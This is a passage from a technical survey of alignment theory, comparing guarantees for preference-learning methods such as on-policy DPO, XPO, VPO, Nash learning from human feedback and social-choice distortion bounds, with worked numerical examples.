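Methods also rank differently depending on whether one counts labels, generated responses or rounds of training. RSO needs no new human labels but may need a huge number of responses. If β = 0.1 and the best response to a prompt has a reward about 1 above what the reference policy typically produces, the filter accepts about one response in 22,000. Dividing the shift from the reference policy to the target policy into 11 steps raises the acceptance rate to about 40% per step. This reduces the number of responses needed only if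 the developer retrains the model at each step and samples from the new model, which adds rounds of training. Without retraining, the 11 filters together would still accept about one response in 22,000.

### From regret to a bound on one policy

Online guarantees often bound the regret, which adds up the gaps of all the policies used during training:

Regret(T) = Σ [J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

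Dividing the regret by T gives the average gap. At least one policy is no worse than average, so the best policy's gap is at most the average regret. For example, if the regret is at most 20√T, then after 10,000 rounds it is at most 2,000, and the best policy's gap is at most 0.2. With one label per round, this matches an offline bound of 20/√n at n = 10,000. But if every round uses 100 labels, the same result requires a million labels, and the offline bound for that many labels would be 0.02.

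The last policy's gap can be larger than the average. For example, gaps of 0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.28 over five rounds average 0.20, but the last policy's gap is 0.28. The developer therefore has to find a good round. Xie and colleagues select the best policy with validation data, which may need labels that T doesn't include. Picking a round at random needs no extra labels, and the expected gap of the chosen policy equals the average.

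Regret also does not always include every policy that generates responses. In several of the methods below, the second response in each pair comes from another policy, and the regret does not increase if that policy performs poorly.

### Exploring with a second policy

The algorithm in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and rewards that are linear in d features. In each round, it fits a reward to all the labels so far and computes the KL-regularised optimum for that reward. This main policy generates the first response in each new pair. An exploring policy generates the second, and is chosen to differ from the main policy in the feature directions where the data leave the most uncertainty. Its KL divergence from the main policy, times β, can't exceed the uncertainty it would reduce.

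The theorem uses about d·log T rounds, each with a batch of dκ²/ε² labels, to reach a regularised gap of ε in some round. Here κ is the inverse slope of the logistic function. With d = 100, κ = 5.1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 650 rounds of 260,000 labels, or 168 million labels in total. A smaller ε requires larger batches but no more rounds.

The total is of order d²κ²/ε², up to logarithms. Zhou and colleagues later analysed a pessimistic method of the kind Zhu and colleagues proposed for fixed datasets, and their bound requires this total multiplied by the comparator's coverage coefficient. In these two upper bounds, exploration therefore replaces the coverage coefficient with a logarithm, although the online bound is for regularised value and the offline bound is for unregularised value.

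If an existing dataset covers the optimal policy well, the second response can come from the reference policy. The theorem for this version assumes that the existing and new datasets are similar in size, as they were for Llama 2, which used about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and 1.4 million new ones.

For neural networks, there is no formula for the uncertainty, so developers use substitutes for the explorer, such as an earlier checkpoint, a higher sampling temperature or the best of several responses. Picking the best of eight responses gives a policy whose KL divergence from the main policy is at most 1.2. However, this method favours responses with high reward-model scores rather than high uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

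### Exploring through a change in the loss

Cen and colleagues avoid estimating uncertainty. Their method, value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), adjusts the reward model's loss by a multiple α of J*(r), the highest regularised value that any policy could achieve if r were the true reward. When new labels are available, VPO subtracts α·J*(r) from the loss, so training favours reward functions under which a very good policy exists. The resulting policy is good if the learned reward function is right, and otherwise the next comparisons help to expose the error. On a fixed dataset, VPO adds α·J*(r) to the loss instead, which makes the method pessimistic.

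Comparisons leave the reward's constant undetermined, and adding a constant to every reward would raise J*(r). Cen and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the reward to average zero over the responses of a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. The closed form then gives

J*(r) = −β·E_cal[log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y))].

In the example with responses A, B and C at β = 1, suppose π_cal is the reference policy. The three log-ratios average −0.309, so J* is 0.309, which equals the optimum's regularised value of 1.309 minus the reference policy's value of 1.

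VPO can therefore train the policy directly, by minimising DPO's loss plus αβ times the average of log π(y) over responses from π_cal. The added term pushes the policy away from π_cal. With its sign reversed, it becomes the supervised loss that earlier sections described as a form of pessimism. Cen and colleagues prove regret bounds for linear rewards and state that the rates match those of ordinary reinforcement learning. According to Xie and colleagues, the May 2024 version of these guarantees depends exponentially on the regularisation parameter.

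Xie and colleagues' exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) uses almost the same loss as VPO, with π_ref as the calibration policy. In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, gets one label, and minimises DPO's loss on all the pairs so far plus α·Σ log π(y′), where the y′ are the responses from π_ref. VPO instead samples both responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues warn that doing this in XPO can stop exploration when β is small. A policy that has collapsed onto one response produces two copies of it, and comparing them gives no information about preferences.

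They also show why ordinary online DPO, which has no exploration term, can fail. With two responses and β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds has a regularised gap of at least 1/8. This happens because the better response is so rare under the reference policy that online DPO never samples it in those rounds. The number of rounds is about 6 at β = 0.05 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

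XPO's theorem bounds the regularised gap by an unspecified constant times

(V_max + R_max)·e^(2·R_max)·√( C_cov·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²T / T ).

It assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy class that contains π*_β, and log-ratios between −V_max/β and V_max/β. The coverability of the class, C_cov, is the smallest coverage coefficient that a single data distribution could achieve for all its policies. For the earlier reference policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, the global coverage coefficient is 1,000, but coverability is at most 3, because a uniform distribution would cover every policy with a coefficient of at most 3. For a single prompt, coverability equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response, so it can still be very large for a flexible language model.

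Suppose C_cov is 3, R_max and V_max are both 1, the class contains a million policies, δ is 0.05 and the hidden constant is 1. The bound is then 1.96 after a million labels, which is uninformative because even the untrained reference policy has a gap of at most 1. The bound falls to 0.28 after 100 million labels.

XPO's loss is generally not convex, even for log-linear policies, but the theorem assumes an exact minimiser. Without the limit on log-ratios, the loss may not have a minimum. If a response from π_ref appears once and loses, shrinking its probability towards zero reduces DPO's loss and sends α·log π(y′) to minus infinity. The theorem's value for α also depends on C_cov, which a developer doesn't know.

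### How coverage improves between rounds

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* explains why online DPO often works well without an exploration term. In the version it analyzes, each round samples n pairs of responses from the current policy, labels them, and fits a new policy to that batch alone with DPO's loss. The analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and log-linear policies, where π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(θ·φ(y)) and the optimal parameters θ* are within distance R of zero.

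Let C(r) be the largest coverage coefficient of π*_β under data from any policy whose parameters are within r of θ*. It equals 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds e^(2r). If the current policy is within r_k of θ*, the next one is, with high probability, within r_(k+1), where

r_(k+1)² = A·C(r_k)/n,

and A collects the other factors. A smaller error improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Taking C(r) = e^(2r), R = 5 and n = 10,000·A gives the following sequence.

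| Round | Error before | Coverage coefficient | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 19.5 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 1.09 | 0.0105 |
| 4 | 0.0105 | 1.02 | 0.0101 |

If all four batches came from the reference policy, the same formula would give an error of 0.74. After the third round, coverage is close to perfect, so the batch size limits how far the error can fall.

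More generally, the theorem shows that if n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until its square reaches order R²/n, which does not contain the coverage coefficient. The squared error also bounds KL(π̂ ‖ π*_β), and the regularised gap is β times that divergence, so the result directly bounds the final policy's regularised gap, without averaging over rounds.

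Batches needn't be the same size. The number of labels needed to shrink the error by a given factor is proportional to C(r)/r², which in this example is 881 at r = 5, 7.4 at r = 1 and 10,200 at r = 0.01. The most labels are therefore needed in the first round, when coverage is poor, and the last, when precision matters.

### A lower bound for every offline method

The paper also proves a minimax lower bound for any method that learns from n pairs sampled from the reference policy. In the construction, each of d responses has its own feature, the optimal policy is nearly uniform, and the reference policy almost never produces some of the responses. The data therefore contain little information about those responses' rewards, and the expected parameter error in Euclidean distance is at least of order √(d·C(R)/n).

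If we leave out constants, logarithms and powers of d, an offline method needs C(R)/ε² labels to reach an error of ε. On-policy DPO needs about log(R/ε) rounds, each with max(C(R), R²/ε²) labels. The totals for R = 5 and C(R) = 22,026 are as follows.

| Target error ε | Offline, at least | On-policy rounds | On-policy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88,000 | 3 | 66,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 4 | 88,000 |
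| 0.01 | 220 million | 7 | 1.75 million |

The offline figure is a lower bound, so no better proof or algorithm can remove the 1/ε² that multiplies the coverage coefficient. Comparing two upper bounds could not have established this.

The separation is between growth rates, so it doesn't give the dataset size at which on-policy training becomes better. The on-policy theorem contains a constant of 52·e⁴, or about 2,800, and higher powers of d than the lower bound. The lower bound also concerns parameter error and KL(π*_β ‖ π̂), while the regularised gap uses the reverse divergence.

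Poor coverage still hurts on-policy DPO, but only in its first batch. The paper says no learner can avoid this and cites Xie and colleagues, but their counterexample covers only online, iterative and offline DPO. XPO's bound avoids the problem because the algorithm searches for promising policies that have not yet produced any data, provided it can solve its optimisation problem.

A well-designed fixed dataset can avoid it too. In a second algorithm, half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen to minimise the largest uncertainty in predicted rewards. Two rounds of order d·R²/ε² labels are enough, whatever the reference policy covers. The lower bound doesn't rule this out because it applies only to responses from the reference policy. But computing the distribution requires fixed features and a separate optimisation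 for every prompt, which isn't practical over all the strings a language model can produce.

### Experiments with repeated labelling

The paper tested on-policy DPO on TL;DR with a Pythia model of 1.4 billion parameters. The on-policy model improved over five rounds, while DPO trained for five epochs on the first round's data stopped improving early and then declined. The on-policy model received five times as many labels, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better coverage from the benefit of more data. The labels came from a fixed reward model, which makes this training online only in the first sense.

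On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. On-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds, while three epochs of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* made a fairer comparison by using the same total number of labelled pairs in both settings. Its offline dataset had 77,000 pairs, while the version that combined old and new data started with 25,000 of them and collected 52,000 more. A 13-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labeller. The paper reports that its methods outperformed DPO and RSO.

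When a reward model supplies the labels, training can use its scores directly instead of converting them into preferences. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that the parameter error then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the reward model's own error. REBEL, an existing method of this kind, replaces the reference policy with the latest policy in every round, so after K rounds its ideal solution is the optimum for temperature β/K. In the example with A, B and C at β = 1, five rounds would raise the probability of A from 0.665 to 0.993. In the chat experiment, REBEL peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five, while a corrected version had reached 44.1% and was still improving.

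### Which pairs to compare

The methods differ in where they get each pair and how many labels they collect before updating the policy. The table omits constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the reward range. The target ε is a regularised gap in the first two rows and a parameter error in the last two.

| Method | Source of the two responses | Labels per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
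| Main policy and explorer | One from each | d/ε² | d |
| XPO | One from the current policy, one from π_ref | 1 | C_cov·log\|Π\|/ε² |
| On-policy DPO | Both from the current policy | max(C(R), R²/ε²) | log(R/ε) |
| Two-round design | Half the pairs from the current policy, half from a fixed design | d·R²/ε² | 2 |

XPO may use the fewest labels when coverability is small, but it refits the policy after every label, which is impractical with human labellers because they work in batches. Xie and colleagues state that the guarantee still holds with larger batches and fewer rounds.

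The choice of pairs also affects how fast gradient steps approach the optimum. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) compares samplers assuming exact gradients. Uniform sampling gives linear convergence, where each step multiplies the error by a constant below 1. The paper's online sampler gives quadratic convergence, where the new error is proportional to the square of the old one. Starting from 0.1, an error that is halved at each step takes 24 steps to fall below 10⁻⁸, while an error that is squared at each step reaches 10⁻⁸ in three.

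This result assumes exact gradients, which have no error from finite data, so it compares samplers by the number of optimisation steps they need, not the number of labels. In the example, a statistical error of 0.01 from a finite dataset would hide most of the difference. For language models, Shi, Zhou and Du approximate the sampler by mixing the logits of different policies, and report an improvement of more than 7.4% over ordinary DPO on the Safe-RLHF dataset.

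### Adding ratings to the comparisons

Collecting new responses improves coverage, but XPO's bound still contains the Bradley-Terry factor e^(2·R_max). *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses that factor by giving each pair in a fixed dataset an estimate of how much better the winning response is.

Their method ML-RDPO adds a squared error to DPO's loss for each pair:

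(rating gap − βρ(y_w, y_l))² / (2V).

The analysis treats each rating gap as the true reward difference plus Gaussian noise of variance V. The regularised gap is then at most of order

√( C_max·min(e^(R_max)·R_max², R_max² + V)·log(|Π|/δ)/n ),

where C_max is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class. The first term in the minimum comes from the votes and the second from the ratings. With V = 1, they compare as follows.

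| R_max | Votes | Ratings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 3,710 | 26 | 143 |

The ratio is how many times more comparisons the bound requires without ratings than with them. Ratings therefore matter most when some responses are far better than others. They don't change C_max, so they don't remove the need for new responses where coverage is poor. Ratings must also be on the Bradley-Terry scale, which a score from 1 to 10 may not be.

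A second method, RDPO, subtracts (β/β₁) times the rating gap from the implicit reward difference inside DPO's loss, so a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. Its bound uses the smaller of DPO's squared error and that of the ratings, but only if the developer sets β₁ from the ratio of the two, which is unknown in practice. When Viano and colleagues swapped the scores in up to 30% of the pairs, RDPO deteriorated quickly at β₁ = 1/40 and hardly changed at β₁ = 1/10.

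RDPO was the best method in three of six comparisons on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. However, accurate ratings lower its effective temperature to ββ₁/(β + β₁). In the main settings, β and β₁ are both 0.1, so RDPO's effective temperature is 0.05, while DPO ran at 0.1. Some of RDPO's advantage may therefore come from moving further from the reference policy.

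## Comparing guarantees that assume different kinds of preference

Almost every bound so far assumes that a single reward function explains the labels. Groups of people can have preferences that no reward function explains, and then there is no best-rewarded policy to compare the trained one with. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Guarantees for this approach limit how far another policy could beat the trained one, rather than how much reward the trained one loses.

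### A policy that no rival beats

A general preference model gives the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers one response to another, for every pair of responses. The margin of policy π over policy π′ is

m(π, π′) = 2·P(π's response beats π′'s response) − 1.

A margin of 0.1 therefore means π wins 55% of comparisons. The Nash policy maximizes its smallest margin over any rival. If the policy class includes mixtures of its members, that smallest margin is zero, because every policy ties with itself. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls this policy the minimax winner.

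The duality gap measures how far a trained policy π̂ is from this ideal. It is the largest margin of any rival over π̂, minus the smallest margin of π̂ over any rival. By symmetry, the gap is twice the first term. A duality gap of 0.2 therefore means that no rival beats π̂ more than 55% of the time.

Suppose three equally large groups rank the responses A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but across the whole population A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. A policy that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons with C, so its duality gap is 2/3. The Nash policy gives each response with probability 1/3, and any other policy wins against it exactly half the time.

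A Bradley-Terry reward can't represent a cycle, so the reward that fits best depends on which pairs the labellers saw. If 80% of comparisons are between A and B and 10% are from each of the other pairs, symmetry puts C's reward midway between the other two. The difference x between A's and B's rewards then satisfies

8·(σ(x) − 2/3) = σ(−x/2) − 2/3,

which gives x = 0.563. The other rows follow in the same way.

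| Share of comparisons: A–B, B–C, C–A | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

A developer can make any of the three responses the favourite without changing anyone's preferences. The second row arises under an ordinary sampling scheme, when the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 8/17 each and C a probability of 1/17. RLHF at β = 0.1 would then answer A 98.9% of the time, even though a policy that always answers C beats this one in 66% of comparisons.

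The Nash policy depends only on the preference probabilities, so with unlimited data on every pair it stays uniform in all four rows. Munos and colleagues give this as one reason to fit a model that takes both responses as input. They also argue that Nash policies change more smoothly as the population changes. In their example, which is a cycle like this one, reward maximisation switches from always giving one response to always giving another when one group's share of the population falls from just above a third to just below. But their comparison leaves out the KL penalty. If the group's share falls by one percentage point, the fitted rewards are only about 0.01, 0 and −0.01. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, RLHF then gives the responses probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

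Nash-MD trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. With a separate parameter for every response, its final policy provably converges to the Nash policy of a KL-regularised game. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this analysis assumes the preference model is known, while later work by Ye and colleagues covers models learned from data, both offline and online.

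### When a reward does explain the preferences

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best rival to any policy always gives the highest-reward response. Its margin over a response whose reward is lower by z is 2σ(z) − 1, or tanh(z/2). If R is the largest possible reward difference, this curve lies between two straight lines, z·tanh(R/2)/R and z/2. Averaging over the trained policy's responses gives

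duality gap ≤ plain gap ≤ D(R) × duality gap, where D(R) = (R/2)/tanh(R/2).

Here the plain gap is measured from the highest-reward response, and a rival can be any policy. D(R) is 1.08 for R = 1, 1.31 for R = 2, 2.53 for R = 5 and 5.00 for R = 10. The regularised optimum from the first example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, has a duality gap of 0.363 and a plain gap of 0.425, which is below the limit of 0.477.

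The two kinds of guarantee are therefore nearly interchangeable when rewards exist and have a moderate range. A method that fits preference probabilities directly, for example by least squares, also avoids the exponential factor κ. Its guarantee on reward instead contains D(R), which grows only linearly with R, but the guarantee requires broader data coverage.

KL regularisation weakens the link. In the regularised game, each player's payoff is its margin minus β times its own KL divergence from the reference policy, plus β times its opponent's. The equilibrium policy is proportional to

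π_ref(y)·exp(m(y, π)/β),

where m(y, π) is the margin of response y over the equilibrium policy itself. This margin takes the place that the reward has in RLHF. For the same three responses, the two methods give the following policies.

| Method | Probabilities | J | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.266 |
| Regularised Nash, β = 1 | 0.477, 0.311, 0.212 | 1.265 | 0.054 |
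| RLHF, β = 2.44 | 0.475, 0.315, 0.209 | 1.266 | 0.054 |

At β = 1, the Nash policy has no gap in its own regularised game, but its J_β is 0.097 below the maximum. Most of this difference comes from scale, because rewards can exceed 1 and margins cannot. Raising RLHF's temperature to 2.44 almost reproduces the Nash policy. The link between the game gap and the J_β gap returns as β approaches zero, since a rival's margin over the Nash policy is at most β times the rival's KL divergence from the reference.

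When the available policies are restricted, the one with the highest expected reward can lose most of its comparisons with another. Suppose a developer can choose between a policy that always earns a reward of 5 and one that earns 6 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The second policy has a lower expected reward, 4.8, but it wins 58.6% of comparisons, because each comparison counts equally however large the difference in reward. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) bounds how much reward a Nash policy can lose in this way. If everyone shares the same reward function, and the best policy permitted by a KL limit earns s less than the highest-reward response, then the Nash policy among those permitted earns at most (D(R) − 1)·s less than that best policy. For R = 5 and s = 0.2, the bound is 0.31.

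### Covering the Nash policy is not enough

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee like χPO's under general preferences. They construct two problems, each with a Nash policy that never gives a response more than twice its probability under the reference policy. Any learner, even one designed for just these two problems, has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons it receives.

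A small example shows why. The reference policy gives A and B with probability 1/2 each and never gives C, and labellers are evenly split between A and B. In the first case, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B, so always answering A is a Nash policy. In the second case, A and B swap roles. The data compare only A and B, so they look the same in both cases. The learner does best by giving each response a third of the time, and in either case some rival then wins 58.3% of comparisons, a duality gap of 1/3.

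The Bradley-Terry model excludes this example, because two responses that tie must have equal rewards and therefore do equally well against C. The goals also differ, since a single-policy guarantee in reward only requires matching policies that the data cover, and A and B match each other, while a Nash guarantee also requires protection against C.

Huang and colleagues show that an iterative version of χPO has a guarantee under what they call local coverage. This condition is stronger than covering the Nash policy alone, but much weaker than covering every policy and much weaker than unilateral coverage, an earlier condition from the theory of two-player games. The algorithm first fits a preference model to the fixed dataset by least squares. In each round, it then scores every response by its estimated margin over the current policy and updates the policy towards high-scoring responses,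 keeping χPO's mixed penalty.

### What RLHF learns from people who disagree

If each labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own reward function, their pooled votes give preference probabilities that usually fit no single reward function. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' analysis implies that RLHF with an unrestricted reward model then ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed out in 2023 that this ranking is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematical identity to Zermelo.

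The Borda count and the average reward can rank answers differently. Suppose a plain answer's reward is 0.5 higher than a detailed answer's for 90% of labellers and 10 lower for the other 10%. The plain answer wins 56.0% of votes, so its fitted reward is 0.24 higher. But its average reward across labellers is 0.55 lower.

A better fitting method would not fix this, because a population in which everyone prefers the plain answer by 0.24 produces the same votes. If the minority's preference were 100 instead of 10, the win rate would hardly change, but the average difference would grow to 9.55. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) uses this idea to prove that for any RLHF algorithm, there is a population whose mean reward is arbitrarily far from the algorithm's output.

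The loss may be much smaller in practice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) relabels chatbot data to simulate three types of user, who prefer long, short or medium-length text. Ordinary reward learning with Llama-3-8B agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and a version that accounted for user types agreed on 93.9%. For direct alignment, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%.

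### Average utility as a common measure

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares RLHF, DPO and Nash learning by the average utility their policies give users. It assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η·(u(y) − u(y′))). The parameter η (β in the paper) measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. At η = 4.6, a user picks a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 in 99% of comparisons.

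A method's distortion is the worst-case value of

(highest average utility of any policy within a KL limit) / (average utility of the method's policy),

with the number of comparisons going to infinity. All methods have the same KL limit. The worst case is over populations, reference policies and limits. A distortion of 2 means that the method always gets at least half of the average utility it could have achieved. In this setting DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the two share every bound.

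Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(η), the factor that links the duality gap to the plain gap. Nash learning achieves exactly D(η), whatever the KL limit. The proof uses the fact that the Nash policy has a margin of at least zero over the policy with the highest average utility. The two straight lines that bound the tanh curve turn this into an inequality between average utilities.

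The lower bound comes from a population whose comparisons don't reveal the best response. Some users give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining users give the special response 0 and each of the others a small utility. The group sizes make every comparison a tie, so no method is likely to find the special response when there are many responses. Two versions of this population at η = 4.6 follow.

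| Utility of an ordinary response to the second group | Size of the first group | Average utility of the special response | Average utility of an ordinary response | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.010 | 2.35 | 0.013 |
| 0.4 | 42.5% | 0.425 | 0.230 | 1.85 | 0.196 |

The first version nearly reaches the highest possible ratio, but its loss is only about 1% of the utility scale. The second has a smaller ratio and a much larger loss. Distortion therefore can't substitute for the suboptimality gap, which is a difference, and the problem with the worst ratio may involve only a small loss.

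If each user provides two or more comparisons, a method could in principle use the links between that person's answers. Halpern and colleagues report that under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. The lower bound still holds for methods that give a response that loses to every other a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. RLHF and Nash learning without a KL limit satisfy this condition.

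### How much worse RLHF can be

Without a KL limit, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most D(η)² and, for large η, at least about η. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reduces the upper bound to 2·D(η) for voters who rank all the candidates.

| η | Nash learning, and the best possible | RLHF: D(η)² | RLHF: 2·D(η) |
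|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 4.6 | 2.35 | 5.51 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer bound improves on the older one only when η is above about 3.8. For large η, it almost matches the lower bound, so RLHF's worst case is about twice as bad as Nash learning's.

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three responses, which could have the following utilities at η = 10.

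| Response | Utility to 99.98% of users | Utility to 0.02% of users | Average utility | Win rate against the popular response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |
| Passable | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.000223 |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.000245 |

Suppose the popular response makes up nearly all the data, while the other two each appear less than once in 21,000 samples. The fitted rewards then depend almost entirely on comparisons with the popular response, and the niche response gets a slightly higher reward than the passable one. If the reference policy almost never gives the popular response, a KL limit of log 2 allows any choice between the other two. RLHF then produces the niche response, which yields about 1/500 of the available utility. Nash learning produces the passable response because it compares the two directly, and 73% of users prefer the passable one.

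The example only works if the data look nothing like the reference policy's own output. If the reference policy gave the popular response even once in a million samples, RLHF would use most of its KL allowance on that response, and the ratio would fall from 500 to about 1.1. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, proves a general version of this for RLHF with clipped rewards. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is of order η·B up to logarithms, where B bounds the log-ratio between the data distribution and the reference policy. When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant. The original paper, which shares an author (Haghtalab) with the reply, had left this case open.

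Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. This applies to datasets that deliberately pair certain responses, but not to the standard set-up in which both come from π_ref.

These rankings concern the worst case over populations whose members disagree. If everyone has the same utilities, RLHF with unlimited data finds the best policy within the KL limit and has a ratio of exactly 1. Nash learning can fall slightly short, as in the three-response example, where RLHF at β = 2.44 had slightly higher reward at the same KL divergence. Nash learning is still the safer choice when the extent of disagreement is unknown.

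The results also set aside most of the difficulties in earlier sections. Gölz and colleagues treat one prompt at a time, with a finite list of responses, unrestricted policies and exact optimisation. Their finite-sample bounds require every response to appear in the data. If the rarest has probability μ_min and each user makes one comparison, the error for Nash learning is at most of order

(1/η)·√(log(mn)/(n·μ_min²)),

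plus a term that shrinks faster, where n is the number of users. For μ_min = 0.001, m = 100 and n = 100 million, the square root is still 0.48. Requiring every response to appear also explains why the theorem is compatible with Huang and colleagues' impossibility result, in which the data never show the dangerous rival.

A policy that uses information about the user can do better than any single compromise. Brodkey and colleagues train one policy that takes into account which of several overlapping groups the user belongs to, and prove that its distortion approaches at most D(η) within every group at once. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the distortion in that group approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the distortion in the worst-served group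 averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

### Axioms

Social choice theorists also judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a rule either has or lacks. Unanimity, one of the weakest axioms, requires the learned reward to rank one response above another if every annotator prefers the first. RLHF with an unrestricted reward model satisfies unanimity, because a response that everyone prefers also has the higher Borda count.

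Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can fail when the reward is linear in fixed features, for the logistic loss and many other convex losses. For example, suppose three responses have a single feature with values 1, 0 and 10, and every annotator ranks them in that order. Ranking the first response above the second requires a positive weight on the feature, while ranking either of them above the third requires a negative one. The feature differences are much larger in the two pairs that include the third response, so when all pairs count equally, the fitted weight is −0.36. The second response then gets a higher reward than the first, even though everyone prefers the first. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer classes of reward model.

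This is another case of misspecification, and it can also affect DPO if its implicit rewards are restricted in the same way. Distortion bounds don't capture it because they assume unrestricted models. On the other hand, the theorem doesn't show how often a unanimous preference is reversed or how much utility is lost.

Another axiom requires that adding near-copies of a response not change the outcome. Halpern and colleagues explain that RLHF violates it because a response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with. In the cycle of A, B and C, including eight paraphrases each of A and B but only one C has the same effect as the sampling imbalance in the table's second row. Weighting each response by how different it is from the others makes reward learning robust to near-copies, but the developer must choose a measure of similarity. Exact copies don't affect the Nash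 policy, though even very close paraphrases can change it.

Axioms and distortion can also rank rules differently. Developers often replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a reward. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each one beats. If one response beats every other, the Copeland rule always selects it, but the Borda count may not. Yet Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound on distortion, 2·D(η), for both. They also show that any deterministic rule that uses only majority results or rounded margins has a distortion of at least about 0.625·η when η is large. Nash learning has a distortion of about 0.5·η, so part of its advantage over such rules comes from randomising between responses.

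## Checking whether the bounds predict what training produces

A bound on the suboptimality gap is informative only if it is below the largest possible gap. For real language models, most of the bounds in earlier sections are far above that maximum, so no experiment can contradict them. Experiments can still test patterns that the bounds suggest, such as poor coverage hurting DPO more than RLHF. These tests must change one factor at a time, but most published comparisons of the two methods change several.

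### The chi-squared bound with numbers in it

χPO, the DPO variant with a chi-squared penalty, has one of the strongest guarantees for a fixed dataset. Huang and colleagues bound its plain gap by V_max·e^(2·R_max)·√(C·log(|Π|/δ)/n), times an unspecified constant. Suppose that constant is 1, the comparator's coverage C is 10, the logarithm is 100, and there are a million comparisons. Let V_max be 2·R_max.

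| Largest reward R_max | Rate at which labellers prefer the best response to the worst | Bound on the gap | Comparisons needed before the bound drops below R_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.47 | 218,000 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9 | 12 million |
| 3 | 95.3% | 77 | 650 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7,000 | 1.9 trillion |

No gap can exceed R_max, so at R_max = 1 the bound excludes about half of the possible gaps. At R_max = 5 the bound is 1,400 times the largest possible gap. A range of 5 is not extreme, because labellers will almost always prefer a sensible answer to gibberish. A second form of the theorem replaces V_max with R_max, which halves every bound in the table, but at R_max = 5 the bound is still 700 times the largest possible gap.

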